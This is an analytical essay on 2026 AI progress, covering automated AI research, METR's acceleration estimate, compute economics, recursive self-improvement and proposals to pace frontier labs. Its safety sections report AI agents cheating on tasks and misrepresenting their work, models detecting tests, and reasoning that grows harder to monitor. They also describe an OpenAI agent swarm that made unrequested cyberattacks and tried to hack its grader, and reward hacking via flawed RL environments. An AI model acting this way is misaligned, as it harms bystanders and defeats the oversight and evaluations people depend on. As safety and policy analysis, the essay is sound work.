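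On 26 October, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, must grow exponentially with the size of the problem, whatever method is used. Researchers had relied on this to argue that many other problems are hard. Anthropic published its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input. This is hard to dismiss as routine use of known techniques, because the model had to find a method that a widely used assumption ruled out.

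A 10% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happened. Some experts also gave low probabilities because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which is unrelated to AI's abilities. But those who said systems built on language models couldn't produce such mathematics were wrong, and the optimists were right about both the method and the result.

Sceptics have some grounds to say that these proofs vindicate the hybrids that Marcus and many AAAI respondents wanted, since Lean is itself a symbolic system and nobody would trust 17 million lines from a language model without a proof checker. Marcus had already made a similar argument in 2025 about models that run computer code while they reason. But a checker can reject a bad step without suggesting a good one, and the labs added it without replacing the transformer. If a network that uses a proof checker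 counts as a hybrid, then the sceptics were right that AI needed symbolic tools, but the labs were already building such hybrids.

Another reply is that the Riemann proof looks more like brute force than understanding. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Other results of the year are easier to learn from. Researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. By October, AI had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked that proof and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

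### What the proofs leave open

Some of the sceptics' criticisms were about how models learn, which no mathematical proof could settle. Claude was trained on far more mathematics than any person could read before it worked on the Riemann hypothesis, so the result is not evidence that it can learn from few examples. The result also did not require a model whose weights keep changing after release. Among the weaknesses listed in the AAAI report, models have most clearly improved at long-term planning, since they now complete much longer tasks.

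These criticisms matter less to a lab's business than they seemed to in 2025. The labs have found a lot of valuable work that models can do without learning the way people do. But checkable proofs suit reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can score every attempt. A job that depends on knowledge a model can pick up only over months in one workplace would be a much harder test, and continual learning might make a large difference there.

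The success of the recipe is also weak evidence of how well rival methods would have done with the same support. Suppose one person believes that some neglected method would have beaten the transformer with equal money, chips and staff, and another believes it would have done worse. Both could have expected the transformer to achieve a great deal with hundreds of billions of dollars behind it, so its achievements give neither much reason to change their mind. The mathematical results of 2026 do refute the stronger claim that nobody could get such results without a different method.

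In September 2016, Google introduced a machine translation system built from LSTMs. In Google's tests, it made about 60% fewer errors than the system it replaced. Nine months later, Google researchers published the transformer, a new architecture, although the LSTM system's results could have suggested that translation no longer needed one.

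## AI doing AI research: scale first, explore later

Frontier labs answer calls for more exploration by arguing that scaling may be the fastest way to explore. Once a lab's models are good enough to do research, it can use thousands of them to look for better methods. OpenAI and Anthropic already hand much of their research work to their models, and METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of this help. So far, though, the documented discoveries are mainly refinements, and the compute to test them still costs money.

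### Waiting for a better researcher

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would need five years to find a replacement for the current recipe. A lab could instead scale for two years and then give the search to AI systems that work four times as fast. It would finish after 2 + 5/4 = 3.25 years, and would have better models to sell in the meantime. If the systems were only 1.5 times as fast, the search would end after 5.3 years, and the lab should have started at once. In general, if people need T years and the systems are s times as fast, a wait of w years pays off when

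$$w < T\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

The argument works only if scaling current methods can produce a good AI researcher. If finding a new method takes an ability that scaling can't provide, such as learning from very few examples, the lab could wait forever. It also depends on the two plans being alternatives, but a lab could scale current methods while people search for new ones.

OpenAI has set dates for this plan. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, reported that the company's chief executive promised an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal, and it set March 2028 as the date for the second. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined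 research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants the 2028 system to advance deep learning itself, still under human supervision.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

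OpenAI seems to have met its goal for September, under a modest definition. Agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but human interns need help too. OpenAI wrote the definition and measured the results itself, and it published less about how agents do on tasks lasting days.

Anthropic describes automated research more as something already happening than as a target. Its essay *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that the share of its R&D work AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose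 from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Automated work needn't use much hardware, since Anthropic put AI-driven research at only about 12% of its R&D compute in July.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had roughly two and a half full-time-equivalent staff studying Anthropic from inside the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models.

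METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period included the first reasoning models, so METR was comparing 2026 with a time when progress was already fast.

The estimate depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make later growth look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

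Internal models also make a large difference to how fast AI progress appears to be. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at the old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. They may also explain why Epoch's public index showed no matching acceleration in 2026.

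METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, with other factors more important in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from other AI developers. Mowshowitz adds that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The 1.9 figure has public evidence behind it, but the 80% is mainly METR's judgement, based partly on evidence it couldn't publish.

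Anthropic had mixed incentives. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But its chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down, and a doubling could trigger commitments in the company's safety policy. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The company's private numbers were therefore close to METR's conclusion before METR published anything.

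METR also tests models itself. It tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on an open-ended research task and a limited version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, concludes from tests of public models that these skills are also getting harder to measure. One likely reason is that METR compares models with people, and having experts attempt tasks that take days or weeks is slow and expensive. METR's tests are therefore becoming less precise just as labs claim that their models can do longer projects.

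### Who bought the experiments?

If AI roughly doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress comes from better methods and larger training runs. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays on its old trend, labour must become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times.

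Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from their internal models, but people are poor judges of such gains. In a METR experiment from early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, started instead from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, coding and other work contribute equally to the result, and the other work doesn't speed up, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 to allow for wordier and less useful code. The estimate is for the second quarter of 2026, and a lot may have changed by October, but it is far below ten.

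The economist Karthik Tadepalli has an explanation that could close much of this gap. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute used for experiments. Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive, so L doubles. With the same compute, progress is 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. Researchers also have more ideas to test, so an extra chip is worth 1.46 times as much to the lab as before. If chips still cost the same, the lab should keep buying them until an extra one is worth no more than it costs, which happens when C has doubled too. Progress is then 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times as fast.

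On a logarithmic scale, AI's direct help accounts for 55% of that gain and the added compute for 45%. METR credited AI with 80% of Anthropic's speed-up. If that 80% is the joint effect of AI and the experiments it made worthwhile, AI's own share is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%, and compute's is 36%. The other 20% has some other cause.

This also makes Kwa's figure easier to believe. If experiments grow along with labour, methods can improve two to three times as fast when researchers are only two to three times as productive. Cotra's figure of four to nine applies when experiments grow no faster than before.

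METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But experiment compute is separate, and METR did not rule it out, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

The weak point is the price of compute. Tadepalli assumes that an extra unit always costs the same, and concedes that this is probably false, because a lab has to buy more chips in a tight market or take them from training and customers. If the price climbs, the lab buys less and AI deserves more of the credit. The effect is easy to work out from the formula, if we assume that an extra unit of progress is always worth the same to the lab:

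| Price of extra compute, each time compute doubles | Compute the lab uses when researchers are twice as productive | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.00 times as much | 55% | 44% |
| Up 15% | 1.66 times as much | 63% | 50% |
| Up 50% | 1.40 times as much | 72% | 57% |
| Doubles | 1.28 times as much | 78% | 62% |

Tadepalli's claim that AI's share is below half therefore fails if the price rises by more than about 15% with each doubling. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026 while Anthropic's compute spending roughly quadrupled. That works out at between 15 and 20% per doubling, though most of the rise would have happened whatever Anthropic bought. AI's share could easily be above or below half.

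But compute still matters in every row. Barlark reports that the price would have to rise about 2.5 times with each doubling for AI to get 80% of the joint gain. If labour and experiments can't easily replace each other, AI's share would stay below 75% even if the price quadrupled.

METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If AI hadn't made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra experiments, so both gains would have been lost. In that sense METR's 80% could be right. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what would happen if a lab had plenty of AI researchers but couldn't get more chips.

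### More ideas for the same chips

Coding agents remove one of the obstacles that Langford described at Microsoft, where a researcher with a clever idea worked too slowly to get far alone. A researcher can now ask agents to write the training code, find the bugs and run the comparisons. This should help unusual ideas most, because the software for conventional ones already exists. One Anthropic employee told METR that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which work, according to Barlark. At OpenAI, experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, though the company notes that its compute had grown too.

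Another Anthropic researcher said they were now "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute for experiments and 20 ideas to test, so each idea gets 5 units. If agents raise the number of ideas to 200 and the compute stays the same, the lab can give each idea half a unit or reject most of them without testing them. Half a unit may be enough to compare two data mixtures, but it is much less likely to show the value of an architecture whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did.

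Other work quickly takes up spare compute, as happened at OpenAI in August. The company restricted experiments on its Astra models for security reasons, and over the following week the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed compute to other models. Few chips sat idle, so an exploratory project has to win out over whatever work is next in the queue.

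METR is less worried about this. According to Barlark, it expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments at Anthropic over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can buy more compute. A lab with less money or fewer chips might run out much sooner.

AI could also help by choosing better ideas. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that models are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. In the earlier invented example, a lab that kept 40% of a discovery's value would explore only if the chance of success was above 16.25%, but the chance was 10%. If a model could throw out half of the ideas that would fail and keep all the good ones, the chance would rise to about 18%, and exploration would become the better investment.

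That depends on the model recognising a good idea of an unfamiliar kind. It has learned from past research, which has lately been mostly about improving transformers. It may be very good at predicting which changes to an optimiser will work, but no better than chance at predicting whether a replacement for backpropagation will. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

People still make the final choice about which ideas to pursue. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. If managers prefer ideas with predictable returns, agents will mostly help them pursue those ideas faster.

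### What AI systems have found so far

The clearest early examples of AI improving AI are refinements. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score each version, and the best ones become the starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve made one calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dates from 1969. The second result is new mathematics, but neither changed how Gemini learns.

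Chan and colleagues list some more ambitious work, including AI systems that, on their own, found better solutions than human experts to an AI safety research problem. They also list a system that thought up research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop was for ideas that had failed, and the paper honestly reported that the system's proposed training method hadn't worked.

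AI systems can invent methods in neighbouring fields. A Claude model, for example, invented the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. So a general inability to have original ideas probably doesn't explain why AI hasn't produced a successor to the transformer.

A better explanation is that one kind of result is much easier to check than the other. A computer can verify a proof about 3-SAT without anyone training a giant model to see whether it holds at scale. A new way to train models may look good in a small test and fail in a large one, or the reverse. The NanoGPT speedrun falls between the two. It gives a clear score within minutes, and human researchers first showed there that the optimiser Muon worked, before Thinking Machines Lab used it for Inkling. An AI system that tried thousands of entries might well find another optimiser as good as Muon. It would be less likely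 to find a network that keeps learning after release, because the contest ends when training does.

The public record may be missing the most important cases, including a breakthrough made by AI, because labs keep their methods secret. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment because they might help competitors. But a lab with such a breakthrough would probably use it in its models, and the models released in 2026 seem to be built with familiar methods.

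According to Chan and colleagues, current systems also sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. This matters more for exploration than for refinement. If an agent falsely reports a 5% gain in efficiency, another run will soon expose it. A false report that a strange new architecture is starting to work could waste months, because people would expect the architecture to perform badly at first.

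### Would the gains feed on themselves?

The scale-first argument becomes much stronger if AI systems that do research can build better ones. Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, examine whether this could cause an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress happen within months. They expect that automated research could produce novel approaches to AI, among other advances.

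The standard model uses the same kind of equation as Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, with labour in place of experiments. Methods A improve at a rate proportional to A^(1−β)L^λ, where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, a better A also means more or faster AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A then follows

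$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

If r = λ/β is greater than 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and if r is less than 1, progress slows down. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

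A feedback loop that looks explosive when only labour matters could fade if limited compute restricts experiments. If a lab has a fixed amount of compute for experiments and Greenblatt's exponents are right, labour contributes only to the power 0.55. Growth then speeds up only if 0.55 × r is greater than 1, so r would have to be above 1.8, near the top of the estimated range. This is a rough calculation, because historical estimates of r may already reflect some shortage of compute.

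Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. Limited data suggest that software improvements alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Experiments don't have to grow that fast if researchers can extrapolate from small models, and AI might find better ways to do that.

AI systems that do AI research would probably speed up some kinds of research more than others. Labs can already predict well how refinements to their current methods will perform at scale, but a new method has no scaling laws yet, so the systems would have to run larger experiments before they could trust it. If so, the feedback loop of AI improving AI would at first mostly speed up refinement, and each success would give a lab more reason to keep the method it had just improved. Exploration would catch up only if the loop also made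 large experiments much cheaper, or produced systems that could judge an unfamiliar method from a small experiment.

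## Safety: is the familiar path the safer one?

If AI systems mostly speed up the refinement of existing methods, labs will go on building models much as they do now. Some safety researchers find that reassuring, because they have spent years learning how these models fail and how to test them. Others think the current methods cause the worst failures. During 2026 some of the safety advantages of these methods began to weaken, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits on how fast the methods should improve.

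### Early warning

A lab that scales or refines existing methods improves its models in small steps, so a dangerous behaviour should appear first in a model too weak to do much damage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the routine as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Ideas that change the whole method come only every few years. Labs can also forecast a model's pretraining loss before they train it, which gives safety teams some notice that a stronger model is coming.

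Steven Byrnes thinks a new learning method would produce highly capable AI with little warning. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that the human brain learns in a way researchers haven't discovered yet, one that needs far less compute than a language model. A small group might find it. Byrnes expects their system to look irrelevant at first, then become far more capable than people after very little further research. Safety researchers would have no series of weaker models to practise on.

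He also expects such a system to be harder to control. Language models learn a lot of decent behaviour by imitating what people write, whereas a system that learned mainly by pursuing rewards would start without it. If he's right, the labs' reluctance to look for a replacement has made everyone safer.

The transformer, the last big replacement for an existing method, arrived gradually. It was introduced in 2017 as a better method for translation, and reaching GPT-3 took three years of scaling. This is weak evidence against Byrnes, though, because the transformer's advantage grew with compute, and he has in mind a method that would need little compute.

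Scaling may also only postpone the jump. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help bring about a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. A frontier lab that found Byrnes's method this way could put far more compute behind it than a small group could. But the lab would have a safety team, which the small group might not.

Progress with current methods has not been steady either. Capability growth sped up sharply in 2024, and OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times faster in early 2026. These were changes of speed rather than overnight jumps, so people had time to notice them. But a safety team planning in 2025 would have expected a fall of 0.06 in loss to take almost three years, based on the slopes that Cotra and Denain fitted with their colleague. At the new rate, it takes less than five months.

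Lessons from weaker models don't always carry over to stronger ones, either. In April 2026 Anthropic had Claude agents study whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. If safety methods can fail to carry over from a small transformer to a large one, sticking with the transformer helps less than it appears to.

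### Reasoning that people can read

A second model can check a reasoning model's intermediate steps for signs of cheating or deceit. This works because the reasoning model learned from human language and reasons in written text, although nobody designed the training method for this purpose. A different method might produce models that reason in a form nobody can read.

Refining an existing method could also make a model's reasoning harder to follow. The full-bandwidth transformer that Langford wanted Microsoft to use passes its hidden state from each step to the next, and a monitor that reads only text would miss whatever that state carried. So whether a lab keeps its existing methods is a poor guide to whether people will still be able to follow its models' reasoning.

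The readable reasoning is getting less useful even without such a change. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan acknowledged several findings to this effect in December 2026. OpenAI found that as pretraining loss falls, models can complete more tasks without written reasoning, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier Claude models at controlling what its reasoning contained when asked to. Kaplan responded that the models doing the monitoring will improve too.

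Tests of a model's behaviour are also becoming less reliable, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase further as loss falls. In an invented worst case, a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't detect a test and never when it does. In 1,000 tests, evaluators would expect ten incidents if the model detected none of the tests, but only one if it detected 90% of them. They might then conclude that the model was ten times as safe as it really is. Detecting a test won't necessarily change a model's behaviour, so the true effect may be much smaller, but evaluators can't assume that it is zero.

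The other way to check a model is to look inside it. Researchers can work out what some parts of a network do, but nobody can yet fully explain how a large model produces its answers. Pachocki describes pretraining as simpler but less interpretable than the techniques that make use of it.

This supports the critics' central complaint that labs are building systems they don't understand. It is also a reason to keep using existing methods. Researchers developed their partial tools for understanding these systems over years of studying transformers, and they might have to rebuild many of those tools for a different kind of network.

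### High scores and real help

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that training pushes systems towards goals that are easy to measure, which may not be what people want. A system rewarded for lower crime figures, for example, might learn to stop people reporting crimes. As such systems took over more decisions, people could gradually lose control. This risk is obvious in RL on scored tasks, where a model can sometimes get a high score by exploiting flaws in the grader.

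An incident in 2026 closely resembled this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. Those affected included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also tried to hack into the grader evaluating them. The damage was small, and Amodei adds that milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

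Labs can fix the graders, but they have many. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, each with tasks and a way to score them. If a lab had 5,000 environments and careful checking left exploitable flaws in only one in a thousand, the model would still train on five flawed ones. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that intensive RL can amplify even a single oversight into misaligned behaviour, and links some recently reported incidents to faulty environments.

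Kaplan thinks larger pretraining runs, by contrast, reduce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic put four models through the same later training and scored each for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better. The scores fell as the pretrained networks grew, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He attributes this to more capable pretrained networks generalising better from their alignment training.

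If that holds up, pretraining and RL don't carry the same risk, and it makes little sense to ask whether "scaling" as a whole is safe. But Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2, which scored best, also showed the most awareness of being tested. The results also helped Kaplan's argument against a rival's proposal to limit pretraining.

Switching methods wouldn't necessarily solve Christiano's problem. The agents that Sutton and Javed want to build would learn from their own experience, so they would depend on a reward even more than today's models do. They would also keep learning after release, which is one of the most commonly proposed goals for exploratory research. When a lab freezes a model's weights, its customers use the same network it tested, and this is one of the few things evaluators can now rely on. If an agent keeps learning,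 a safety test from March might be little help in predicting how it behaves in June.

### Scientist AI

Some researchers want to explore new approaches for safety reasons. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, proposed a design called Scientist AI with Michael Cohen and other colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system would have no goals of its own and would be designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that might explain the available data, and another would answer questions using all the plausible theories, weighted by probability.

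Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action a causes harm, given the data D:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_{T} P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

Each T is a theory of how the world works. In an invented example, one theory has a 90% probability and implies that an action is harmless, while another has a 10% probability and implies a 30% chance of disaster. The estimated risk is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would allow it.

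No computer can list and weigh every plausible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the result. People would then have to trust a network they don't fully understand, as they do now. The guardrail would also have to understand the plans of agents that might be cleverer than it is. And someone could turn a very good question-answerer into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer.

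These are reasons to test the idea, but testing it takes money. Bengio launched a non-profit called LawZero to do this in June 2025, with about $30 million from donors. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute that year, more than 250 times as much. Economic theory would predict a gap like this, because customers pay for agents that do the work, whereas if Scientist AI prevented a catastrophe, most of the benefit would go to people who had never paid for it. A working guardrail would still be useful to a lab whose agents might otherwise attack strangers' computers, so a lab might well adopt the design after someone else had shown that it worked.

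### How much safety research the labs do

Scientist AI may struggle for support because it is exploratory, because it is about safety, or for both reasons. Studies of what labs publish help a little to tell these reasons apart. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The companies had published plenty of work on some approaches but few or no papers on others, including designing systems to be safe from the start. The researchers didn't expect the companies to gain much more reason to work on that approach.

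That fits the rest of the evidence on exploration. Safety work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and improves the lab's existing recipe, while a safe replacement for that recipe does neither.

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke tried to measure whether safety's share of research was growing. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, used a language model to classify each one from its title, and fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but clearly falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety.

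Anthropic's fall may not be real. A commenter pointed out that the company publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment site, which Finke hadn't counted. DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, such as biology, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its research. Another commenter's more basic objection was that labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable but are often willing to publish safety work, so publications will tend to overstate safety's share of research on those models.

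Spending figures avoid that problem but are even scarcer. In the one week for which Anthropic has published figures, safety accounted for about 6% of its R&D compute, though safety research usually needs less compute than other work. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that labs neglect exploratory safety research, but little evidence either way about safety research as a whole.

### Laws that count compute

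Scaling existing methods has also been convenient for lawmakers. As long as larger training runs produced better models, a government could identify the most dangerous ones by counting training operations, which a company can estimate before training begins. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 for its strictest duties on general-purpose models.

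In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (January 2025) warned that such rules assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs, at a time when companies were turning to reasoning instead. A model can do more by thinking for longer, without extra training, so a count of training operations won't reflect the improvement.

Better methods cause a larger problem. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today. If methods improve threefold a year, as the older estimates suggest, it will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were already under the American threshold.

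Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the lower threshold would cover that capability for about two years and one month longer. If it falls sixfold a year, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated from benchmarks, the extension is about 15 months. Each reduction also covers more models that nobody considers dangerous. Inkling's pretraining would just cross 10^25, although the model was well behind the frontier. A threshold based on a company's total R&D compute would last longer, because labs still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments even when the final training run is small.

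International agreements face the same difficulty. Under a proposal called Plan A, countries could safely publish algorithmic advances because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. The forum user backslashN worries that if frontier models need fewer than 10^26 operations, unmonitored clusters may already be large enough, or may soon be.

### Amodei's call to slow down

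Amodei's September essay argued that, beyond setting better thresholds, labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He cited the attack by OpenAI's agents and AI's growing part in building its successors, which he thought had made progress drastically faster since about that summer. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had also signed an open letter that, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

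In 2023, Amodei saw little point in slowing down because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, researchers had models worth studying. He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. This builds on the early-warning argument by adding that a warning is useful only if people have time to act on it.

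His plan started with outside evaluators who would work inside each lab with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, and according to 机器之心, OpenAI has since done so too. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

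In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, but still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on securing its models' weights.

Six weeks is expensive for a company with Anthropic's compute contracts, but it's short compared with the year or two that Amodei said would help. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that even a year or two wouldn't be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years. He wants labs to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that when Anthropic tries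 to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices, it also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead also speeds up the field.

### A limit on loss

Pachocki proposed a way to slow down when he published OpenAI's loss curve on 22 November. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. His example of a sufficient advance was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits could follow. He argued that loss summarises general ability in one number and that labs can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

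The proposal is urgent if his expectations are right. He expects transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and he thinks current methods of auditing models will get worse. OpenAI's internal model from November had a loss of 0.732. If loss keeps falling at METR's fitted rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four, or roughly February to March 2027.

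Loss is hard to compare directly between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models have the same total loss, 910, on the same passage. If one company cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the first reports a loss of 0.91 per token and the second 0.70. The companies could fix this by testing every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters. OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments weren't hard.

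Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but had three objections to using loss as the limit. One was that loss doesn't measure what RL adds, so a loss limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. This is a strong objection to a limit on loss alone, though Pachocki had asked for other measurements too.

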